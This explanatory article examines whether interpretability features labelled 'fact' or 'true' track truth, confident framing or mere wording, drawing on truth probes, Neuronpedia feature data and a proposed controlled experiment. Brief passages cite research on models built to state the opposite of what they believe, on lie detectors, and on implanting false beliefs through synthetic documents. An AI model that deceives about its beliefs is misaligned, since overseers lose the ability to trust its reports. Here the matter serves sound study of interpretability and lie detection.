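# Do language model features for "fact" track truth or only words?

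## Features, truth probes and three possible readings

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work by looking inside them. Much of it concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can now break a model's internal state down into a very large number of components, called features. Many features respond to one recognisable kind of input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. Some respond to words such as "fact", "facts" and "true".

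A feature like that might be where the model represents a claim as true. It might instead detect the word "fact", or claims presented as settled, whether or not they are true. All three would look much the same on a quick inspection. Telling them apart requires some idea of what a feature is, what the other tools measure, and what "true" can mean for a text predictor.

### Tokens, layers and features

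A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Inside a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward block then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything added so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.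 In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

The individual numbers in these vectors rarely mean much by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned set. With h for the residual-stream vector, it works like this:

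`f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)`

`h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec`

In the first equation, W_enc is a grid of learned weights with one row for each feature. Multiplying a row by h gives a number that is large when h contains that feature's pattern. The constant b_enc shifts the number up or down, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result, f, lists each feature's activation, which is how strongly the feature is present. The second equation approximately reconstructs h from these activations. Each feature has a column in W_dec, which is its direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant vector b_dec. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, so most features are zero on any given token.

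In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. So a model may have a truth signal even if nobody finds a truth feature in its autoencoder.

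Nobody can read examples for 34 million features, so researchers have another language model write a short label for each one. The model bases the label on text that activates the feature or on the feature's promoted tokens, which are the vocabulary items whose scores rise most when one multiplies the feature's direction directly by the output matrix. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the descriptions of a few features fit about a thousand activating examples each. This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They had more trouble testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which is the test that matters for "fact". A label such as "statements of fact" could fit every example that activates a feature, even if the feature stays at zero on "Paris is in France".

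### Probes and steering

An autoencoder learns its features without anyone telling it what to look for. A truth probe starts from labels. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run them through the model, save the residual-stream vector (usually at the final token) and train a classifier on the saved vectors. The standard linear version is

`p = sigmoid(w·h + b)`

where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. That number is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The learned vector w is the truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives the geometric picture: if a flat surface separates the vectors for true statements from those for false ones, the truth direction is the line at right angles to it. Simplicity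 is deliberate here. As the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns, a more complex probe may score higher by inferring something that the network itself does not use.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every true statement above every false one gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores the false statements higher. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found values close to 0 when they applied some probes trained on plain sentences to negated ones. One can also use AUROC to score a single feature's activation.

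Steering changes the vector h to h + αd while the model runs, where d is the direction of a feature or probe and α sets how far to push and which way. Clamping is a related method that holds a feature at a chosen activation. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Such an effect shows that the direction influences the output, but it may not show what the direction represents.

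### Three readings of a "fact" feature

A feature that is strongly active in passages about facts can be read in three ways. On the lexical reading, it responds to a word or its usual phrases, whatever the passage claims. On the assertion reading, it responds to a claim being presented as verified or established, whether or not the claim is true. On the truth reading, the most ambitious of the three, it responds to a claim being true, or to the model representing it as true, whatever the wording. These readings lead to different predictions for as few as three short sentences.

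| Sentence | Lexical reading | Assertion reading | Truth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a fact that Paris is in Japan" | active | active | inactive |
| "Surveyors have confirmed that Paris is in Japan" | inactive | active | inactive |
| "Paris is in France" | inactive | weak or inactive | active |

The word "weak" is needed because any plain statement asserts something. "Paris is in France" lacks only a sign that anyone has checked it. Real features may also not fit the table neatly. A feature that responds to "fact", "confirmed", "proven" and a dozen similar words would look like an assertion feature on a small set of examples, and only tests with a wide range of wordings would show the difference.

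It also matters where in the sentence the feature is measured. Information in these models moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation on "fact" in "It is a fact that Paris is in Japan" cannot depend on "Japan". Even a strong activation there is therefore no evidence for the truth reading. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about truth probes, noting that "The city of Riga is in" cannot carry a truth signal before "Latvia" appears. A fair test measures the feature at or after the end of the claim, or moves the word to the end, as in "Paris is in Japan, and that is a fact".

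### Four things called "truth"

The truth reading has an ambiguity of its own, since researchers use "truth" for at least four things.

In one sense, a statement is true if it matches the world. "Paris is in France" is true whatever any model has learned. Most probe studies use this sense in practice. Poulis and colleagues, for example, define truth as agreement with the dataset's labels, which people write by checking statements against the world.

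What a model represents as true can differ from what is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may have no basis for calling it true or false. They argue that probes need a third category for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts.

Researchers can also measure the model's own answers, for example with P(True), which *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses alongside classifiers trained on activations. The researcher shows the model a statement, asks it to choose A for correct or B for incorrect, and divides the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. The answer may not match what the model represents internally. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 test models that state the opposite of what their written reasoning indicates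 they believe, and concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Role-play complicates this further. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer as characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and asked whether detectors flag the resulting falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs.

Last, a feature might track how probable a text is. A model assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A popular myth can easily get a higher probability than an awkwardly worded truth, so some datasets in this field are designed to separate probability from truth. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses one called "likely", which contains text with no factual content. The dataset labels tokens by whether the model's own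 output distribution makes them likely, so a classifier trained on it learns plausibility.

### The world only by way of training

Once the autoencoder is trained, a feature's activation depends only on the model's input text and its trained weights. The feature has no other source of information about the world. If the training text is consistently wrong about something, even an ideal truth feature will be wrong about it, and this would not count against the truth reading.

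In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if some falsehood were true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They trained ordinary truth probes on unrelated general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classed the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions came mostly from the most egregious group of falsehoods, which included an inverse cube law of gravity.

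A stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed the limits of that result. The same researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then searched for any single direction that would separate the false ones from true statements. They found directions that worked for most of the false facts, failing only for the most plausible. It is hard to say whether the model "disbelieved" the false facts that could be separated, because Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probe partly relied on the unusually high number of words for surprise in the invented documents.

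Why would a text predictor separate true from false in the first place? Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so that spotting one falsehood helps to predict the next. They trained a very small transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject, its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is in can predict the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, the improvement in its prediction loss approaches

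`H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)`

which is zero when every sequence is correct and largest when half are. The small network did come to separate true from false along a straight line. But "true" in that setting only means the attribute that most often follows the subject in training, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth signal in full-sized models in similar terms, as consistency with the majority of the training examples.

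Their evidence that real text behaves this way is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels follow the style of FactBank, an earlier corpus that records how a text presents an event, so the clustered mentions may well be denials ("the minister did not resign") more than false claims. If so, the measurement doesn't separate what a text asserts from what is true.

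### Why correlation is not enough

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains what probes detect by noting that smoke carries information about fire. A feature whose activation rises with truth carries information about truth in the same sense, but this is a weak claim. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that style, topic and frequency all correlate with truth in ordinary text. A feature that responded to encyclopedic prose would therefore correlate with truth quite well.

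Careful datasets can only partly isolate truth from other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that researchers need well-settled claims to train and test on, and that on such claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Even perfect accuracy on those claims can't show whether a probe detects truth or scientific consensus.

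Philosophers who write about representation usually require more. Harding, whose 2023 criteria Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, asks that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the model use the pattern in doing its task, and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting. A truth feature, for example, should be able to activate in error on a false claim. Not everyone agrees that this capacity for error needs its own test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the test out on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and Herrmann and Levinstein think it is redundant for truth. All three accounts require, in some form, that the model use the pattern.

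Herrmann and Levinstein's own proposal is a set of four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy requires readings from the representation to be mostly right on questions the model ought to be able to answer. These include where cities are located, but not the merits of Keynesian economics. Researchers can test accuracy with labelled true and false statements, but some of the false ones must be presented as established fact. Otherwise, a feature that tracks only whether a statement is presented as fact could pass the test.

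Coherence means that negating a claim should reverse its reading, while rephrasing it should leave the reading unchanged. The same method should also work on combined claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Controlled changes to the input test this most directly. For example, a feature that only detects the word "fact" fails when the word is left out.

Uniformity requires that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that the same decoding works for all of them. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for arithmetic would not qualify. Researchers test for uniformity by fitting a probe on one domain and applying it to another. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is partly for the researcher's benefit, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way nobody knows how to read.

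Use requires that the model draw on the representation as one would draw on a belief when it produces its output. Interventions such as steering can provide evidence of this. In one example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model must advise someone going out in the rain, and the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. They concede that the test is harder than it is for grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is". A belief's effect on the output depends on what else the model is doing, and a system trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs.

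Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to linear probes. In large models, they report strong accuracy, moderate coherence and reliable changes in behaviour under steering. The directions also held up across domains when the training data were diverse. They found these directions by training on truth labels. The same results still have to be shown for a feature that an autoencoder learned without labels and that another model then named "fact".

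## What features for "fact" respond to and promote

Anyone can inspect these features on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many open models. A page typically gives one or more automatically generated labels, the tokens the feature promotes and the share of tokens on which it is active. Some pages also list passages with the feature's activation in each. All of this comes from ordinary text and the model's weights. It doesn't include tests of whether a feature's activation changes when a true claim is made false, so the pages are more useful for ruling out interpretations of a feature than for confirming one.

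### Computing promoted tokens

In symbols, the multiplication that gives a feature's promoted tokens is

`scores = W_U d`

where d is the feature's direction and W_U is the output matrix. The result has one number per token: roughly, how much each unit of activation would raise that token's score if the direction went straight to the output. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, call the full set of numbers the feature's logit weight distribution, "logit" being the technical name for a token's score. Neuronpedia's pages show the highest and lowest entries. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use a variant that first passes d through the model's final normalisation step.

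The size of a score means little outside its own autoencoder. Doubling a feature's direction and halving its activations would double all its scores without changing what the feature contributes to the model.

The calculation also skips every later layer. Bloom and Lin caution that a feature's direct effect on the output is only part of its total effect. *Query Lens* tries to add the effects that pass through later parts of the model. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the calculation's main limitation is that it assumes the middle of the model uses the same vector space as the output.

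GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that appears often below, uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end. A feature in an early layer that detects "facts" will therefore tend to promote "facts" too, because the vector it detects is nearly the same as the one used to score that token.

### "The fact that" in GPT-2 small

The most informative Neuronpedia page is for feature 10100 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The feature is active on 0.086% of tokens, and the page lists 56 passages that activate it, always on the word "that". The forty passages with the highest activations all contain "fact that", starting with "the fact that the rest of his family was home". Lower down the list, other words come before "that".

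| Phrase | Activation on "that" | Does the phrase commit the writer to the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| "the fact that" and close variants | 18.3 to 34.2 | yes |
| "the reality that" | 12.2, 13.7 | yes |
| "to the extent that" | 12.3, 13.4 | no |
| "Fact that", without "the" | 12.9 | yes |
| "for the simple reason that" | 9.3, 9.6 | yes |
| "the knowledge that" | 7.6 | yes |
| "the likelihood that" | 7.3 | no |
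| "the idea that" | 3.4, 5.5 | no |
| "announcement that" | 4.2 | no |
| "The only problem is that" | 3.7 | yes |

At first this looks like sensitivity to presupposition, which is what a phrase takes for granted. Someone who writes "the fact that he left" assumes that he left, while someone who writes "the idea that he left" need not. A feature that tracked this difference would fit the assertion reading.

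The middle of the table fits poorly with the idea that activation depends on whether the writer treats the clause as true. "To the extent that" doesn't treat the clause as true, yet its activations match those for "the reality that". "The knowledge that" and "the likelihood that" come out almost equal, though only the first treats the clause as true. The passage with "Fact that" but no "the" reaches 12.9, while the listed sentences that open with "The fact that" all exceed 29, even though dropping "the" doesn't change what the writer takes for granted. Each comparison rests on only one or two passages, but together they look more like a response to a common phrase, with weaker responses to similar phrases.

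The promoted tokens also suggest that the feature tracks grammar. They include "they" (0.76) and "we" (0.62), either of which could begin the clause, and no form of "fact" or "true". Two features in later layers show the pattern more clearly. Feature 14981 in layer 9, which one of its Neuronpedia labels describes as "the repeated phrase 'the fact that'", promotes "they", "someone", "we" and "humans". Feature 1012 in layer 7, which has a similar label, promotes "lends", "implies" and "coincides", verbs that could follow the whole clause, as in "the fact that he left implies". To predict text, a model has to predict the clause and then the verb, whether or not the clause is true.

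Feature 10100 also has neighbours in layer 5. Neuronpedia labels one "Given that", associates another with "in that", and labels two more simply "that". This resembles feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a broad feature such as "math" with narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry" (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*). On that view, feature 10100 is one piece of a broader category for "that" clauses.

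None of this tests whether the features track truth, because the list never contrasts true clauses with false ones. "The fact that planets travel on elliptical paths" reaches 29.5, but there is no matching sentence about square paths. Such a sentence would give the same value on "that" anyway, because the two sentences would differ only after that word. Feature 1012 may be a better candidate for a test at the end of the clause. It is active on 0.298% of tokens, more than three times as many as feature 10100, and it promotes words that come after the clause. It may therefore stay active until the clause ends, but this is a guess from the promoted tokens.

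### Other features for "fact"

Feature 19851 in GPT-2 small can track only words, not truth. According to Neuronpedia, its autoencoder reads the residual stream before layer 0 has run, when each vector contains only the token and its position. The feature's activation on "facts" at a given position is therefore the same in any text, true or false.

The feature most strongly promotes "facts" (3.66) and its variants, followed by "truths" (1.77), "factual" (1.77), "realities" (1.65) and "truth" (1.57). These other words presumably appear because words with similar uses have similar vectors. So finding "truth" among a feature's promoted tokens is very weak evidence that the feature tracks truth.

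Some features respond to part of a word. According to Neuronpedia, feature 14464, which reads GPT-2 small's stream one layer later, promotes "Fact" (1.31) but also "ories" (0.81) and "ual" (0.78), the endings of "factories" and "factual". Another feature on Neuronpedia activates on the letters "fact" in "fact-checking", "factories" and "factoextra", the name of a software package.

Features for "fact" in Google's Gemma models can extend beyond English. Neuronpedia has three labels for feature 12771 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, all about "fact" or "the fact that". Its top tokens are mostly English forms of "fact", but they also include "Tatsache", the German word for "fact", at 0.96. Neuronpedia labels feature 2212, in layer 15 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, "phrases that indicate a fact or assertion". The tokens it promotes include "Tatsache", the Romanian "faptul" ("the fact"), and the conjunctions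 "Daß" and "kwamba", which mean "that" in German and Swahili. This could be much the same construction that feature 10100 responds to, in several languages. Such a construction is more abstract than a spelling, but "Tatsache" can introduce a false claim as easily as "fact" can.

A different phrase, "in fact", seems to explain feature 7915 in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature's Neuronpedia label is "statements that include the word 'fact'", but the token it promotes most is the Italian "anzi" ("rather" or "on the contrary"), at 1.11. The next tokens are "even" and its equivalents in Indonesian, Turkish and German, a Japanese word for "rather" and the Chinese for "in fact". Writers use "in fact" to strengthen or correct what they have just said, as in "It wasn't cheap. In fact, it cost more than the car." The label mentions the word "fact" but not this use of the phrase.

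Feature 77553, in layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, is about trivia. It comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict a feedforward block's output from its input. The activating texts on Neuronpedia include requests for "fun facts" and headings such as "Pizza facts", and the promoted tokens include "trivia" and the Russian and French words for "statistics". None of the three readings describes this feature well, because it seems to respond to a genre, and a list of fun facts belongs to that genre even if half its entries are wrong.

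Neuronpedia labels feature 84527 in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B "statements or claims that provide factual confirmation or evidence", which is the label closest to the assertion reading. The feature promotes "true" and "truth" as well as "fact", but only "fact" and its variants stand out at all, and "fact" itself scores just 0.11. The tokens "true" and "truth" score 0.07, the same as the meaningless fragment "ackbar", and "-navbar", at the bottom of the list, is just as far below zero.

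Two more Gemma features have labels that describe a concept, but they mostly promote forms of the word "fact". Neuronpedia labels feature 9287, in layer 9 of Gemma-2-2B, "statements asserting a particular reality or fact", and all ten of its promoted tokens are forms of "fact". Feature 416, in layer 6 of the older Gemma-2B, is labeled "the concept of facts or truths within passages and discussions". Eight of its ten promoted tokens are forms of "fact", and the other two are "chrysler" and "lijah". Either feature might still respond to "Surveyors have confirmed that", which doesn't contain the word "fact". That would be evidence that the feature responds to assertions. Promoted tokens can't show whether it does, because they reflect the feature's effect on the model's output, not which inputs activate it.

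### A feature for "true"

A feature for "true" seems a more natural place to look for truth. Feature 6671, also in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, has the label "statements affirming or asserting truth" on Neuronpedia. Its highest listed activation, 46.9, is on "true" in a sentence that begins "It's true that Sen. Bernie Sanders".

The feature responds almost as strongly to denials. "This isn't necessarily true" reaches 43.6, "That, unfortunately, is not true" reaches 43.0 and "Except none of it is true" reaches 40.6. A question, "Is that true in the math world?", reaches 40.7. In these passages "true" refers back to an earlier claim, which the model has had a chance to process. If the writers were right to deny these claims, the feature is about as active on falsehoods as on truths. The denials also don't fit the reading that the feature tracks assertion, since a writer who denies a claim isn't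 presenting it as established. This is the closest to a controlled comparison in any of these records, and it contradicts the feature's label.

The feature seems to respond when someone raises the question of whether a statement is true, whatever the answer, rather than to the word "true" alone. Activation falls to 6.7 on "true American hero" and 7.1 on "In true Deus Ex style", where "true" means "genuine". "Dream come true" is in between, at about 21. Exceptions such as "they are not true Americans", which reaches 30.5, make sense because the model has not yet seen "Americans" when it processes "true", and "they are not true" could have been the whole sentence. This response is more specific than the lexical reading predicts, but it does not indicate which claims are true.

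The tokens that feature 6671 promotes include "believer" (0.81), "positives" (0.64) and "patriot" (0.62). All three follow "true" when it means "genuine", the use on which the feature is least active. Someone who labelled the feature from this list alone might call it a feature for loyalty or religion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature for which both the activating text and the promoted tokens are informative. It activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

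### How labels mislead

Feature 19851, which can only detect a word, has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "references to factual information or data", and GPT-4o mini correctly wrote "occurrences of the word 'facts'". The newer model is not always the better labeller. For feature 14464, also on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo named the word "Fact", while GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or terms related to factual accuracy or verification".

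Labels like "the word 'facts'" and "factual information" both fit the evidence given to the labelling model. According to Neuronpedia, one of its methods gives the model 24 tokens around the highest activation, the token where the activation peaks and the top ten promoted tokens. The settings list no passages in which the feature stays inactive. Both labels make the same prediction about every passage that contains the word. To choose between them, a labeller would need the feature's activation on a passage full of factual information that never uses the word.

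Another method on Neuronpedia adapts OpenAI's original labelling procedure. Since May 2025, its instructions have been to write concise labels without openings such as "phrases related to", which may make a label sound more certain even when the evidence is the same.

Labelling features from their strongest examples adds a bias. For feature 10100, a labeller would have to read past forty passages containing "fact that" to reach "to the extent that". One of the feature's labels on Neuronpedia mentions the recurring phrase "the fact that", but also "statements presenting assertions or conclusions", which is an interpretation that the passages don't test.

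Researchers usually check a feature's label by asking a second language model to predict from it which texts activate the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a detection test that gives this model the label and a mix of texts that activate the feature and random texts that don't. Random texts seldom contain the word "fact", so a label about the word and a label about verified claims could both score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases, which are texts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature itself. For feature 10100, these might be passages with "Given that" or "in that".

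Human review gives a rough idea of how often labels fail. Kim and colleagues studied all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, each with labels from three models. Three experts each judged 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. By the resulting counts, the labels described 45% to 51% of the features well. However, the classifier's judgments agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers built with an AI model's help.

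The most relevant labeling mistake in the study's categories is one where every label for a feature leaves out a shared surface pattern, such as a common piece of a word. This was fairly rare, affecting 16 of the 233 features in the reference set, though one expert said surface patterns were easier to overlook than meanings. More often, the problem was that a feature had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. Bad labels can also affect later work. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) analyzed apparent errors by models trained to explain features and traced 43.5% of them to low-quality automatic labels that had served as the answer key.

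Templeton and colleagues had trouble testing whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without using labels to write the test texts. For each feature in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten similar ones and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with near-perfect scores on a standard label test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, so the failures were probably not due to poor passages.

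*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) held meaning fixed and changed the wording. It tested Gemma-3-27B features whose Neuronpedia labels described content and which were active at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. When the English was reworded, these features failed to activate 14.8% of the time in layer 16 and 7.3% in layer 53. On Serbian versions of the same sentences, the failure rate rose from 21.0% in layer 16 to 30.1% in layer 53. In layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as on the same Serbian in Latin script, though the two scripts convert letter for letter.

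Karne selected these features because they seemed to follow meaning, yet they still missed about one in ten English paraphrases. A "fact" feature's failure to activate on one reworded claim is therefore poor evidence that it tracks only words. To support that reading, the failures would need to coincide with the word's absence across many sentences.

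## Changing the words while holding the truth fixed

In ordinary text, the word "fact", confident framing and true claims tend to appear together, so the passages that activate a feature most strongly are weak evidence of which of the three it depends on. To find out, a researcher has to write sentences that contain some of them without the others. No published study appears to have done this in full for a "fact" feature, but the experiment is simple to design, and work on "reasoning" features gives some idea of what the results might be.

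### Eight sentences about Paris

Each property can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. Each sentence below has 13 words and contains either "have confirmed that" or "are unsure whether", followed by either "it is a fact that" or "it is the case that". The last two phrases mean much the same thing. The researcher records the feature's activation on the final full stop, because the model has processed the whole claim by then. The activations in the last column are invented for illustration.

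| Sentence | Lexical reading | Assertion reading | Truth reading | Activation (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyors have confirmed that it is a fact that Paris is in France. | active | active | active | 9 |
| Surveyors have confirmed that it is a fact that Paris is in Japan. | active | active | inactive | 8 |
| Surveyors are unsure whether it is a fact that Paris is in France. | active | inactive | active | 7 |
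| Surveyors are unsure whether it is a fact that Paris is in Japan. | active | inactive | inactive | 6 |
| Surveyors have confirmed that it is the case that Paris is in France. | inactive | active | active | 3 |
| Surveyors have confirmed that it is the case that Paris is in Japan. | inactive | active | inactive | 3 |
| Surveyors are unsure whether it is the case that Paris is in France. | inactive | inactive | active | 0 |
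| Surveyors are unsure whether it is the case that Paris is in Japan. | inactive | inactive | inactive | 0 |

The main effect of a property is the average activation over the four sentences that have it, minus the average over the four that don't:

`word: (9 + 8 + 7 + 6)/4 − (3 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 7.5 − 1.5 = 6.0`

`framing: (9 + 8 + 3 + 3)/4 − (7 + 6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 5.75 − 3.25 = 2.5`

`truth: (9 + 7 + 3 + 0)/4 − (8 + 6 + 3 + 0)/4 = 4.75 − 4.25 = 0.5`

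Each average mixes the other two properties in equal amounts, so their contributions cancel. This imaginary feature is mostly a word detector, with some sensitivity to framing and little or none to truth.

Main effects can also be misleading. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on true claims that surveyors have confirmed, and zero on everything else. Its main effects are 5 for truth and 5 for framing, the same as for a feature that adds 5 when a claim is true and 5 when it is confirmed. To tell the two features apart, the researcher has to compute the effect of truth separately for confirmed and unconfirmed claims. The effects are 10 and 0 for the first feature, and 5 and 5 for the second. The difference matters because a feature that tracks the truth of the whole sentence would produce the first pattern. For example, "Surveyors are unsure whether it is the case that Paris is in France"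 is presumably false, even though the claim inside it is true.

The zeros in the table could also hide differences, because two sentences that both score zero may have had quite different values before the ReLU step. Recording those values avoids the problem.

One city is not enough, because a feature for France would appear to track truth in these sentences. The full set should also place Tokyo in both countries, so that each country's name is equally common in true and false claims. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses similar minimal pairs, which differ in a single content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting the model's vectors for the two sentences cancels the topic and wording they share, but not the word that differs. The study also measures how many of the facts the model can complete unaided. Any version of the experiment should include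 this check, because a truth effect of zero is uninformative if the model doesn't know where the city is.

One can check the finished sentences by training a classifier on their wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording predicts truth at close to chance on most of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used in 2023 to find truth directions. In its example of how a text classifier can go wrong, a classifier that had memorised pairs of cities and countries from one dataset scored 0.35, where guessing gives 0.5, on a copy with "not" inserted in the sentences and the labels flipped. On a balanced set of sentences like those above, a text classifier should easily detect the word and the framing but do no better than chance on truth.

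Each property also needs several wordings. In one analysis from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained to detect an instruction to deceive from four wordings scored between 0.404 and 1.000 on a fifth, depending on the wording and the layer. Researchers could borrow some framings from *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which has five pairs such as "The following statement is factually true" and "The following statement is factually false". All ten framings contain a form of "fact", so the pairs reverse the framing while keeping the word, and researchers would still have to write versions without it.

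### Injecting words into unrelated text

The closest worked example concerns features for reasoning. Researchers often look for these by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and picking the features that differ most. But step-by-step solutions contain many words like "wait", "first" and "let", so a feature that detects one of those words would also differ. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether word detection explains the features that such comparisons find.

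They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each up to 64 tokens long, and gave each passage a score for each feature, which was the feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

`d = (mean score on reasoning − mean score on other text) / pooled standard deviation`

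A d of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart. The top 100 features in each run became the candidates, and their average d was between 0.675 and 1.043 in the main runs.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most on reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into general text in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding a three-token phrase. They then recomputed d between 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without, and classified each feature by its largest d. If the difference was statistically significant, a d of at least 0.8 made the feature "token-driven", 0.5 to 0.8 "partially token-driven" and 0.2 to 0.5 "weakly token-driven". They called the rest "context-dependent".

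In the 14 main runs, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven groups. Across all 22 runs, the range was 43% to 96%. The results varied a lot between models.

| Model | Runs | Candidates with d of at least 0.8 | Candidates with d of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 39% to 66% | 72% to 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 | 23% to 54% | 45% to 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 25%, 46% | 59%, 77% |
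| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 26%, 37% | 67%, 83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 6%, 8% | 43%, 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1%, 2% | 43%, 56% |

The other two runs repeated the test on Gemma-3-4B with different ways of ranking features, and gave 95% and 96%.

The headline range includes weak effects, and most of the features that responded in the two Gemma 2 models responded only weakly. Several of the "fact" features on Neuronpedia come from Gemma-2-2B, so inserting "fact" may not strongly activate them, even though similar insertions worked in Gemma 3.

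Ma and colleagues report activations for one layer of Gemma-3-12B, which show how much of the normal response the inserted tokens produce. The candid
features' average activation rose from 416.5 to 549.8 with the insertions, almost matching the 558.3 on real reasoning. But a few very active features can dominate an average, and the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, about a third of the way to the 144.2 on real reasoning. Fewer features responded to the inserted tokens in this run than in any of the other 13 main runs, so the others may well show a larger effect.

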